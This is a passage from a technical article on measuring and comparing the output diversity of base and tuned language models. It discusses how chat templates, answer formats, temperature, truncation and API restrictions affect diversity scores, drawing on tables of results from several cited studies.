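3. A plain dialogue, which has only the words "user" and "assistant" as labels.
4. The bare request.

The comparison covered three models and three tasks. Replacing or removing the special tokens increased diversity only modestly. The plain dialogue gave more diverse answers than the full and fake templates, but the bare request gave much more diverse answers than the plain dialogue. Stripping the special tokens while leaving the role labels therefore does not fully remove the template's effect.

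In the prompts listed for Qwen, some steps change more than one thing. The default system prompt disappears at the same step as the last of the special strings, so a change in the results there could come from either. The fake version also asks for "a news article", while the others ask for "a news".

For 128 requests, Yun and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's next-token distribution over the first 50 tokens. Entropy was lower with a template, particularly near the start of the answer. This suggests how a template could reduce diversity, because an early choice of topic or opening phrase limits everything after it, and a small loss of entropy there can make whole answers alike.

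Bare requests may also produce more diverse output because they are unfamiliar. Developers train tuned models on templated text, so a request without a template may make the model's predictions less certain and its output more varied. A retraining test helps separate this explanation from the previous one. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of instructions, once with a chat template and once without. Bare requests match the format the second model was trained on. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The distances are averages over the six embedding tasks.

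| Training format | Prompt format | Embedding distance | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Bare request | 0.52 | 24% | 16% |
| No template | Bare request | 0.51 | 44% | 31% |
| Base model | – | – | 26% | 18% |

On average, the model trained without a template is about as diverse as the template-trained model given a bare request. This suggests that the template markers reduce diversity, rather than that the unfamiliar format of a bare request increases it. Results vary by task. On ROCStory, the distance is 0.36 with the template, 0.47 with a bare request to the same model, and 0.40 for the model trained without a template, so most of the gain disappears once the bare request is familiar. On two question-answering sets, the model trained without a template was the most diverse of the three. Travel and book recommendations reversed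 the usual result, with higher entropy under the template than with a bare request to the same model. Each condition had only one training run, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

Two milder changes had little effect. Picking a template at random from several gave an average distance of 0.40, slightly below the single template's. Making a third of the training data ordinary text without a template raised the average distance only to 0.43.

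The two accuracy columns show that the template-trained model scored 15 percentage points lower on each test with the bare request than with its template. The model trained without a template did at least as well as the template-trained model with its template, so the drop comes from the mismatch between training and use. Yun and colleagues saw the same pattern in open-ended questions. They drew up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions and used a reward model to pick the best, and the full template gave better results than the bare request at every number of draws. But accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 16% to 30% with the bare request.

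On both tests in the table, the template-trained model scores close to its base model when given a bare request. The bare request may undo part of the tuning's effect on behavior. If so, comparing base and tuned models on bare requests will understate how much training changed the answers users see.

### System prompts and requests for variety

System prompts are harder to assess than templates because neither Yun's study nor the census isolates them. Of the five full templates above, only Qwen's has a system prompt, and Yun and colleagues did not test that template without it. Qwen also had the largest average gain from the bare request, but one model is not enough to tell whether the system prompt contributed. Parikh used no system prompt.

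The closest evidence on system prompts comes from instructions to vary the answers, since developers could put similar wording in a system prompt. Yun and colleagues asked a small Llama model to be creative, with its chat template still in place. The distance on ROCStory rose from 0.20 to 0.23, well below the 0.38 from the bare request. Travel recommendations became more varied than with the bare request (3.51 against 3.13), but book recommendations became much less varied (0.95, down from 2.15).

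Asking for unusual answers can replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to name "an unusual fruit", they gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain prompt, but 44% of the answers were durian and the three most common fruits made up 84%. A one-sentence instruction can raise the number of different answers while leaving them concentrated, and as the book recommendations show, it can also lower diversity.

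A matched comparison should use the same system prompt for both models, or none for either. Leaving the field empty may not be enough, because a template like Qwen's can insert its default text. If both models get a system prompt, a neutral sentence works better than an identity line such as "You are Qwen", which would be odd to send to another company's model. An as-served comparison should keep each model's default system prompt. If the developer changed that default between releases, the crossed design should vary the system prompt as well as the template.

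### Answer formats

The user's request can also specify a format, such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, measured how this affects answers. Parikh reused the census's one-word method, 31 prompts and 44 models, collecting four answers per prompt. A script stripped the formatting before comparing the words, so brackets and quotation marks couldn't affect the score.

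Only the last sentence of each prompt changed. Instead of "Reply with one word only", it asked for the word as JSON, XML, YAML or CSV, or inside square brackets. Parikh scored the answers in each format against other models' answers in the same format. The changes below cover only models that followed the format at least 90% of the time. The last column shows the share of answers to "Pick a word" that were "serendipity".

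| Format | Change in surprisal (bits) | Self-distinctness | "Serendipity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 0.42 | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 0.39 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 0.40 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 0.42 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 0.43 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 0.43 | 41% |

The reductions for JSON and XML (p = 0.0002 and 0.002) and the rise for brackets (p = 0.009) are statistically significant, but the changes for YAML and CSV could be noise. Self-distinctness hardly changed in any format. JSON therefore made the models more like one another without making each of them much more repetitive, so measuring only within-model diversity would have missed most of the effect.

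Parikh suggests that training for tool use is the main cause, because models learn to call other software in JSON and XML. That would explain why JSON and XML differed from YAML and CSV, but not why all four formats raised the share of "serendipity". Parikh allows that ordinary training text plays a part. If tool-use training is the main cause, the effect could differ between generations, since developers have changed that training over time.

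Switching from chat to JSON affects models differently. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32 and GPT-4 Turbo fell by 0.87, but Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already close to the panel's usual ones, fell by only 0.05. The switch would therefore change the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, and all six became more conventional.

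Some scores rose because other models' answers changed. Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.56 bits under JSON even though its own answers changed less than a typical model's. The other models' answers had converged, which made Maverick's look rarer. A tester can detect this by comparing a model's plain and JSON answers directly, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the drift check.

Format can also change which unusual answers a model repeatedly gives. Parikh took 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave something other than the panel's favorite and drew 20 new answers in each format. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them. Claude Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a color in chat but named it every time in JSON. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in all 20 chat runs and "apple" in all 20 JSON runs.

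Many services can force valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the format. On the 36 models that supported this, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the service also enforced it. Almost all of the drop comes from the request, so switching off enforcement won't remove it. Parikh tested only one wording per format, so these results don't show how much the exact phrasing matters.

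The instruction "Reply with one word only" is also a format choice, and Parikh tested its effect by dropping it and taking the first definite answer in each reply. "Oak" made up 94% of the tree answers with the instruction and 95% without it, but the favorite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because a one-word reply favors painters known by a single surname. Models' scores with and without the instruction correlated at only 0.58. The one-word prompts are therefore reliable for finding the panel's common answers, but less reliable for predicting which model will be the most varied in ordinary prose.

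Both models in a comparison should get the same answer format, and it should be the one the intended use requires. For example, someone whose software reads JSON should test in JSON. An older model that cannot produce the format reliably needs to be handled separately, because its formatting failures can be mistaken for unusual answers.

### Role markers and reasoning text

A template can nearly halve a diversity score, but Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their work on Olmo 3 that format alone does not explain much of the diversity lost in training. They followed three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct line starts from the first Think checkpoint and learns from a wider range of sources, without reasoning text. Both then go through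 preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-Zero line applies RL directly to the base model.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity. The Think and Instruct lines end up with similar diversity but lose it at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the training data. In their account, the Think line's narrow set of two teachers left little diversity for DPO to remove, while the Instruct line entered DPO with more. This is plausible, but the lines also have different starting points, which could also explain the difference.

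Reasoning first might also narrow the Think models' answers, so all three checkpoints were rerun with an empty reasoning block. Without reasoning, diversity rose on the two news summarization tasks, as it did on the Reddit summaries described earlier, and quality fell on the news tasks too. Across the three summarization tasks, the final checkpoint's average distance rose from 0.115 to 0.237, about halfway to the base model's 0.361. On the other 12 tasks, its average was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model.

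This does not contradict Yun's results, because a bare request removes the role markers, while an empty reasoning block adds text to the prompt and leaves them in place, so any narrowing they cause can continue. It also does not contradict the census, in which most models gave less conventional answers with reasoning off, because surprisal measures how far a model's answers are from other models' answers, not how much its own answers vary.

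A rough calculation suggests that the template alone does not account for Olmo's loss of diversity. Among Yun's five models, the largest average gain in diversity from a bare request was 71%. The same gain would raise the final Think version from 0.12 to 0.20 over all 15 tasks, still far below the base model's 0.32. This is only an indication, because the two studies used different tasks, temperatures and embedding models. Running the Olmo checkpoints with bare requests would settle the question.

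### Four ways to compare a base model with a tuned one

The simplest way is to send both models the same bare prompt, with no chat template. This makes the input identical, so the comparison should usually include it as one condition. But the tuned model then lacks the chat format it was trained on and may partly revert to base-like behavior, while the base model may not answer at all. The base model is more likely to answer if the answer is a natural continuation of the prompt. For example, "The name of a tree is" works better for a base model than "Name a tree", and a tuned model can continue it too.

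Few-shot prompts go further by showing several finished examples before the real question, from which a base model can infer that it should answer and in what form. But the examples can also influence what it answers. If they pair "tool" with "hammer" and "flower" with "rose", the most popular answers in the census, both models may favor obvious answers, and unusual examples could have the opposite effect. Using several sets of examples guards against this. All samples for one diversity score should use the same set, because changing the examples would itself add variety. The scores can then be averaged over the sets.

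Running each model in its native format (plain text for the base model, the chat template for the tuned model) shows what people get from each. It is the weakest choice for measuring the effect of training, because the result also includes the effect of every difference in format. The census's training-stage results show how large this problem can be. Parikh drew 20 answers per prompt from each checkpoint of four openly published model lines. Each table cell gives the surprisal and, in brackets, the entropy of the model's own answers, both in bits.

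| Model line | Base | SFT | DPO | RL or final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (3.19) | 2.44 (1.35) | 2.18 (1.15) | 2.15 (1.09) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 (3.04) | 3.74 (1.87) | 3.36 (1.49) | 3.26 (1.43) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (3.92) | 5.62 (2.93) | 5.75 (2.88) | 5.92 (3.00) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 6.81 (3.41) | – | – | 3.57 (2.04) |

In the three lines with intermediate checkpoints, the big drop comes at SFT, when the prompt also changes from plain text to a chat template. The base models' raw continuations include text that is not really an answer, which inflates their surprisal. The Tülu base model's entropy is 3.92 bits, close to the 4.32-bit maximum for 20 samples, so its answers were nearly all different. The later changes are easier to interpret because every checkpoint from SFT onward uses a chat format. These changes are small, and in Tülu they move slightly away from the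 panel's usual answers.

The fourth way avoids sampling. The tester chooses a list $L$ of possible answers, reads off the probability that the model gives to each after the prompt $x$, and rescales:

$$q(a) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{b \in L} P(b \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a base model gives "oak" a probability of 0.02 and "maple" and "pine" 0.01 each, with the rest going to continuations that don't answer the question. Sampling would produce "oak" only about once in 50 tries, but its share among the three answers is 0.5, which shows a clear preference.

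This is how Parikh found that Olmo 3.1 already leaned toward the panel's favorites before fine-tuning. The other base models did too. Across all the base models, the favorite ranked first in 56–68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Yet when sampled, Tülu's base model gave the favorite only 5% of the time. Much of the apparent distance between base models and the panel therefore reflects how base models respond to a prompt.

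However, the base models did not share every top answer. Olmo 3.1 32B was asked to pick a word about 200 times at each training stage. The base model never answered "serendipity", but the word was the top answer after SFT, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL.

A fixed list can miss changes like this one because it leaves out other possible answers. Parikh's list also came from the panel's favorites, so it can show whether a base model shares them but not how many rarer answers the model would give. A study of diversity should add rare answers to the list and examine the entropy of $q$ as well as the top rank. The prompts need to match here too, since Parikh framed them differently for base and tuned models. Scoring the tuned models in both a plain question-and-answer layout and a chat turn would show how much of any remaining difference comes from the template.

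## Setting temperature and truncation

Reading off probabilities works for short answers from a known list. To compare stories, summaries or ordinary prose, a tester has to sample, which means choosing a temperature and a truncation rule. Testers usually give both models the same values, which is easy to describe and repeat, but the same values can affect two models very differently.

### Why the same temperature has different effects

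Suppose an old model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its successor has a clear favorite and gives them 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. (These numbers are invented.) Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The entropies, in bits, are as follows.

| Temperature | Old model | Successor | Measured loss |
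|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.05 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.51 | 23% |

Although the weights are the same in every row, the measured loss ranges from 23% to 97% because temperature changes the ratio between two probabilities. At T = 0.5, it squares the ratio. The ratio between the old model's top two answers goes from 4:3 to 16:9, so both still appear often. The successor's goes from 18:1 to 324:1, so the second answer almost disappears.

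A temperature of 1 without truncation is arguably the right reference, because the software then samples from exactly the probabilities the model computed. But users may get a different setting, and a score at one setting can't be converted into a score at another, because a long answer takes hundreds of draws, some from broad distributions and some from peaked ones, and temperature affects each differently. The mix of distributions also depends on the chat template, which lowers next-token entropy and can weaken the effect of temperature, and on the tokenizer, which determines how many draws a word takes.

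### What truncation adds

Truncation can widen the gap further. At T = 1, top-p at 0.8 keeps the old model's three most likely answers, leaving 1.53 bits of entropy. The successor's most likely answer exceeds the threshold on its own, so its entropy is zero and the measured loss is 100%. Its other three answers, which had a combined probability of 10%, can no longer appear in any number of samples.

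The result also depends on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first.

| Model and settings | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| Successor, T = 2, top-p 0.8 | 3 answers, 1.17 bits | 1 answer, 0 bits |
| Old model, T = 0.5, top-p 0.8 | 2 answers, 0.94 bits | 3 answers, 1.39 bits |

If temperature is applied before top-p, a high temperature flattens the distribution, so top-p keeps more answers to reach 0.8. A low temperature has the opposite effect. Min-p also depends on the order. With min-p at 0.1 and T = 2, it keeps all four of the successor's answers if temperature is applied first, but only one if truncation is applied first. Top-k does not depend on the order, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

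Two runs with the same reported temperature and top-p can differ noticeably. A tester should record the temperature, every truncation rule with its value, the order in which the software applies them, and the software version. Published descriptions are often unclear. Guo and colleagues give their main settings as "nucleus sampling (t=0.6) and top-k sampling (k=0.9)", but k is a number of tokens and can't be 0.9. They probably used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9.

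### When one fixed temperature is enough

The same study provides the best case for comparing models at a single fixed temperature. Guo and colleagues had six tuned models of around 7 billion parameters continue stories at a range of temperatures. Most of the models kept the same diversity ranking across that range. They concluded in 2024 that one temperature is enough for a consistent evaluation, and used 0.6 in their other experiments.

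Vocabulary became more varied as the temperature rose. Sentence structure mostly fluctuated, although it became less varied in Olmo and Falcon, which had much less pretraining than the other models. Semantic diversity showed no consistent trend, which fits Tevet and Berant's view that decoding settings mostly change the form of a text.

This is reasonable support if the goal is only to rank several similar tuned models, but weaker support for a study of within-model diversity, because each model wrote one story per prompt. Stories for different prompts already differ in meaning, so temperature has less effect on the measured diversity. A model that wrote the same story every time it saw a given prompt could still score well on diversity.

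The temperature test also included only tuned models. A base model's distributions can be much broader than a tuned model's, so a shared temperature is more likely to distort a comparison between the two.

Even when the ranking of models is stable across settings, the size of the gap between them can vary. In the invented example, the old model is more diverse at every temperature, but a tester could report a loss of 23% or 97% depending on the setting. Measuring how much diversity fell, or which training stage removed more of it, requires more than one setting.

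### How much the size of a gap can move

Developers may recommend different settings for different models, and using them can change the measured diversity gap between those models. When Karouzos and colleagues reran the Olmo 3 base model at its recommended settings instead of the settings shared by all models, its average scores changed only modestly, but the changes varied widely across tasks and metrics.

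The table compares the base model at each setting with the final reasoning version, which ran only at the common setting. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and WritingPrompts is a set of story prompts.

| Score | Base, common setting | Base, recommended setting | Final version | Change from common | Change from recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, all 15 tasks | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.117 | −64% | −68% |
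| Embedding distance, MBPP | 0.291 | 0.431 | 0.089 | −69% | −79% |
| EAD, WritingPrompts | 0.234 | 0.357 | 0.80 | +242% | +124% |

The semantic loss is large in both columns, so the study's main finding does not depend on the common setting. On average, the common setting slightly understates the loss. The lexical gain on stories, like the average lexical gain, depends much more on the setting. EAD more than triples at the common setting but only slightly more than doubles when the base model uses its recommended setting.

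The metrics also differ in their sensitivity to these settings. When the base model moved to the common setting, a score based on whether pairs of answers contradict each other fell by only 3% on average, far less than EAD did. A tester who checked only that score could conclude that the settings hardly matter.

This check varies temperature and top-p together, between the recommended settings (1.0 and 0.7) and the common ones (0.6 and 0.95), and the two changes have opposite effects on diversity. The average fall in embedding distance may therefore be the net result of two larger effects that partly cancel. Running the other two combinations (1.0 with 0.95, and 0.6 with 0.7) would separate them. The check also can't show how the tuned models would respond to a change of settings, because Karouzos and colleagues reran only the base model.

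### Whether a higher temperature undoes the loss

Liu (2026; not the Liu of the EAD metric) argues in *The Alignment Tax* that raising the temperature can't undo much of the change from training, though it might if training only sharpened a model's distributions. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, then grouped answers that shared enough of their two-character sequences. The score is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. At temperature 1, it was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. Liu then reran the tuned version at three other settings.

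| Setting | Questions with one group | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0 | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 |
| T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 |
| T = 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 |

Liu concludes that the repetition comes from what the model learned and that no change to decoding can undo it. The table can't support such a broad claim, because all three alternatives make sampling less random than the baseline and so wouldn't be expected to reduce repetition. The increases may also be noise, since the 95% interval for top-p 0.9 runs from 27% to 40% and includes the baseline value. The score is also coarse. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cut the average number of groups by 17% but barely changed the share of questions with only one group.

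A smaller test by Liu did use a higher temperature, sampling five answers to each of 50 questions. The share of questions whose five answers all fell into one group dropped from 62% at T = 0.3 to 38% at T = 1.5, so more random sampling reduced repetition, but much of it remained. With 50 questions, the 38% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It can't be compared with the 28.5% above, because five answers are more likely than ten to fall into one group.

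The length limit also matters. The main runs cut answers off at 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit to 200 on 50 questions, the share fell from 32% to 8%, a much bigger change than any in the table. Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, because longer answers are less likely to pass the similarity threshold.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) provide more convincing evidence because they tested two versions of one model at the same temperatures. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on fiction, then used reinforcement learning to reward sets of stories that varied in genre, style, tone and names. They compared this model with the ordinary tuned version on 100 prompts, with ten stories per prompt. The table shows mean embedding distance, halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

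| Temperature | Ordinary tuned model | Diversity-trained model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.116 | 0.215 | 0.099 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.225 | 0.107 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.226 | 0.101 | 1.81 |
| 1.1 | 0.131 | 0.231 | 0.100 | 1.76 |
| 1.2 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.098 | 1.71 |

The ordinary model scores far lower at its highest temperature than the diversity-trained model does at its lowest. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 adds 0.022 to the ordinary model's score, while diversity training adds about 0.10 at every temperature. A difference in temperature within this range therefore can't account for the gap. Testing at any of the five temperatures alone would have given the right ranking and nearly the same difference, although the ratio between the two scores shrinks as the temperature rises.

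If the ordinary model's score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 0.215 at a temperature of about 2.6. That is a rough guess, because scores can rise faster once the text starts to degrade. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested no temperatures above 1.2 and did not report quality scores for each temperature. At temperature 1, the diversity-trained model had the higher average quality (0.990 against 0.922), so its extra variety did not come from worse stories.

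### Running a sweep

A sweep runs every model at a series of settings and plots diversity against quality. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) traces the method to a 2018 proposal by Caccia and colleagues. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that comparisons should cover a range of diversity levels instead of a single point. The plot must include quality because a high temperature can inflate diversity scores by making the output worse. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) warns of this effect and gives 1.5 as an example. The last two papers study diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it token by token, but the argument also applies to ordinary language models.

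The steps are as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, chat template, length limit, truncation rule and order of operations.
2. Choose a range of temperatures, such as 0.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2, and add each model's recommended settings.
3. Draw the same number of answers per prompt from every model at every setting.
4. Score diversity and quality on the same answers.
5. Plot one point for each setting, with quality on one axis and diversity on the other, and join each model's temperature points in order.
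6. Resample whole prompts to get intervals, keeping all the settings for a prompt together.

The temperature range should extend above 1 when testing whether a successor can match its predecessor's diversity, because the successor's output may need to be more random than its own distribution provides. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) varied temperature from 0 to 1, top-p from 0 to 1 and top-k from 1 to the whole vocabulary. Each range runs from always picking the most likely token to sampling from the model's own distribution, which suits a comparison of decoding methods.

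Min-p can extend the usable temperature range because it removes more unlikely tokens than top-p does at high temperatures, as in the earlier rainbow example. The curve then describes the models under min-p, and both models need the same min-p value.

A weak quality measure can make diversity seem to increase without any loss of quality. Guo and colleagues measured how closely each story's wording and meaning matched its prompt, and found only a minor drop as the temperature rose. But a story can stay on topic even when its plot is incoherent, and they also warn that automatic scores of this kind generally agree only weakly with human judgment.

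The short-story study includes a clear example of diversity without quality. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained Llama with a competing method, DDPO. At temperature 1, the DDPO model had a slightly higher embedding distance than their own model (0.236 versus 0.226), but only 1.7% of its stories were complete. Human raters gave its sets of stories 2.95 out of 5 for diversity and 1.79 for quality, compared with 3.87 and 4.02 for the other model.

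### Comparing at equal quality

Once the curves exist, a tester can compare the models' diversity at the same quality. The tester chooses a quality level, finds the two neighboring settings on either side of it on each model's curve, and interpolates the diversity score between them. The tester should set the level before anyone sees the results, so that it can't be picked to favor one model. In this invented sweep, quality is the share of answers that a judge accepts.

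| Temperature | Old model: distance | Old model: quality | Successor: distance | Successor: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.12 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 74% | 0.18 | 88% |
| 1.4 | 0.42 | 50% | 0.30 | 80% |
| 1.8 | 0.55 | 20% | 0.34 | 50% |

At a temperature of 1, the successor is 40% less diverse than the old model. At 80% quality, it is a third more diverse, scoring 0.30 against about 0.225 for the old model (interpolated between its first two rows). Both results are correct because the successor's answers are more alike at any one temperature, but their quality holds up better as temperature rises. Someone who needs 80% of the answers to be acceptable can therefore get more variety from the successor.

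The curves cross at about 72% quality. Below that, the old model is more diverse, with 0.37 against 0.33 at 60% quality. The report should show which model is more diverse in each part of the range and include intervals, because the order near the crossing may be uncertain.

The old model has no data above 82%. Extending its curve by eye would be a guess, so the comparison should stop there unless running the old model at a lower temperature yields data above 82%.

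This problem can be severe for base models. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 base model solved 1.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on the first try, compared with 87.7% for the final reasoning version. A lower temperature might help the base model somewhat but is unlikely to close this gap. The tester could match the two models' scores only by raising the reasoning version's temperature until its code stopped working, and the resulting diversity would consist mostly of errors.

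Comparing models at equal quality assumes that the quality score means the same thing for both. If the judge prefers the newer model's style, that model can run at a higher temperature and still match the older one's score, so it will look more diverse than it should. The comparison is also more useful to a buyer than to someone studying training. The newer model may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to diversity, which lets it run at a higher temperature for the same quality. Its measured diversity can then rise even if training made its distributions narrower.

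### Matching entropy on a calibration set

Another option is to give each model its own temperature, chosen so that both reach the same entropy. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech-generating models, does something similar with a different target. It tests a range of temperatures for each model on a development set, finds the two neighboring temperatures whose scores fall on either side of the target, interpolates between them and rounds to the nearest 0.01. It then uses that temperature on the test set. It reports quality but does not use it to choose the temperature.

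For a target entropy $H^*$ between the values $H_1$ and $H_2$ measured at temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, the estimate is

$$\hat{T} = T_1 + (T_2 - T_1)\,\frac{H^* - H_1}{H_2 - H_1}.$$

The successor in the first example has an entropy of 0.62 bits at T = 1 and 1.51 bits at T = 2. For a target of 1.2 bits, the formula gives a temperature of 1.65, but the entropy at 1.65 is 1.31 bits because the curve is not a straight line. The tester should therefore run each model at its estimated temperature and, if it misses the target, interpolate again over a smaller interval. The tester should do this on prompts that are not in the test set, since otherwise the temperature partly fits the noise in the test answers.

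Matching gives the models equal entropy by design, so entropy can no longer be the result. The useful results are the temperature each model needs to reach that entropy, its quality at that temperature, and its scores on other measures. Matching is especially helpful for surprisal, which depends partly on how widely a model samples. Parikh's rerun of the two DeepSeek models at temperature 0 matched them crudely. Matching at a higher entropy would also control for how widely they sample, without limiting each model to one answer per prompt.

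Two models can have the same entropy but different distributions. The successor needs a temperature of about 3.6 to reach the old model's 1.85 bits. Its probabilities are then 0.46, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, compared with the old model's 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This example has only four answers, all of them sensible. With a full vocabulary, raising the temperature to 3.6 would probably fill the text with nonsense long before the answers became as varied as the old model's.

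It also matters which entropy the tester matches. When Liu followed Mistral-7B through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, the average entropy of its next-token distributions fell by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The average number of groups among ten answers fell by only 14%, from 9.28 to 8.01. Matching next-token entropy would therefore not have matched the variety of whole answers. Next-token entropy also isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers. For short answers, it is better to match the entropy of the answers themselves, with the same number of samples from each model.

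### Reporting the whole curve

A tester who runs a sweep should publish all the results, including the scores at every setting, their intervals and the number of answers. Readers can then pick the quality level or temperature that matters to them, and later testers can find a setting that matches their own. A single summary, such as the average diversity over all temperatures, depends on which temperatures the tester included and can hide a point where the models' curves cross.

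Testing many decoding settings can take a lot of compute. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) tested 57 combinations of model and decoding setting, with 6,220 samples for each, or about 355,000 in total. A smaller sweep starts with a few widely spaced temperatures on part of the prompt set and adds more temperatures where the curves come close or quality starts to fall. If even that takes too much compute, testing two settings is much better than testing one. Running both models at each model's recommended settings takes four runs and shows whether the gap between the models depends on which of the two settings is used.

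### What a sweep cannot recover

Temperature never changes which token is most likely. If training changed a model's most likely token from "oak" to "pine", "pine" will remain the most likely at every temperature, and raising the temperature will only bring the probabilities of all the options closer together. A temperature sweep can undo a uniform sharpening of the logits, as in the earlier example where a temperature of 1.5 restored the old distribution exactly, but not a change in how the tokens are ranked.

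The same temperature also applies to every token in an answer, but training may have narrowed a model's choice of topic without narrowing its choice of words. Suppose the topic follows the successor's peaked distribution and the wording follows the old model's broad one. Raising the temperature to 3.6 brings the topic's entropy back to 1.85 bits, but it also makes the four wordings almost equally likely, at 29%, 27%, 24% and 20%, so the model picks poor wordings almost as often as good ones.

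If the software truncates before it applies temperature, a higher temperature can't bring back an answer that truncation has removed. A tester who sees diversity stay flat as temperature rises should rerun a few points with truncation off before concluding that the model can't produce more varied answers.

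## Checking that a served model applies the settings requested

Diversity also stays flat as the requested temperature rises if the service never applies it. This is common with commercial models. Parikh reran the one-word census at a requested temperature of 0, and 47 of the 105 models gave answers about as varied as before. Two hosted models may therefore sample differently even when sent the same temperature.

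### What can happen to a temperature setting

A tester's script sends requests to a hosted model through an API. The company running the model can apply the requested temperature, reject the request with an error, or accept the request and ignore the temperature. An error is less harmful than an ignored temperature because the tester sees it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted sampling settings in recent releases. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* and *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's migration guide, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, which Parikh used for the census, passes each request to a company that hosts the model.

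| Model and interface | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning by default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI | Error | On |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI | Available only with reasoning off | Off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI | Available only with reasoning off | On, medium effort |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI | Unavailable, since reasoning can't be turned off | On, medium effort |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Error for any non-default value | Off |
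| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | Error for any non-default value | On |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenRouter | Available | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter | Ignored without an error | Off |

A script that sets a temperature of 0.7 and leaves reasoning at its default setting works on GPT-5.4. On GPT-6.1 Terra, the script also has to turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have no option to turn reasoning off, so a temperature sweep can't include them.

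The last row of the table describes the most serious problem for a diversity comparison. Suppose a tester uses OpenRouter to measure the output diversity of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 at several temperatures. Sonnet 4.6's diversity may rise with temperature, while Sonnet 5's will stay flat because every request to it gets the same sampling. The tester could wrongly conclude that training made Sonnet 5 insensitive to temperature.

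Two models can sometimes be compared at the same temperature even if one has a fixed setting. According to an error message a user quotes in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. If the service really samples at 1, a tester can run the other model at 1 too. But the tester can't match the models at any other temperature, or try other values to confirm that the service samples at 1.

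Some services accept a temperature but limit its range or the other settings that can be used with it. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, Claude's temperature on Amazon's hosting service runs from 0 to 1, so a tester there can't raise it above 1 to see whether a successor can match a more varied predecessor. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1 does not accept temperature and top-p in the same request, and Anthropic applies the same rule to Sonnet 4.5. A tester therefore couldn't give either model the shared setting that Karouzos and colleagues used for Olmo 3, which specified both temperature and top-p.

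### Defaults that don't appear in the script

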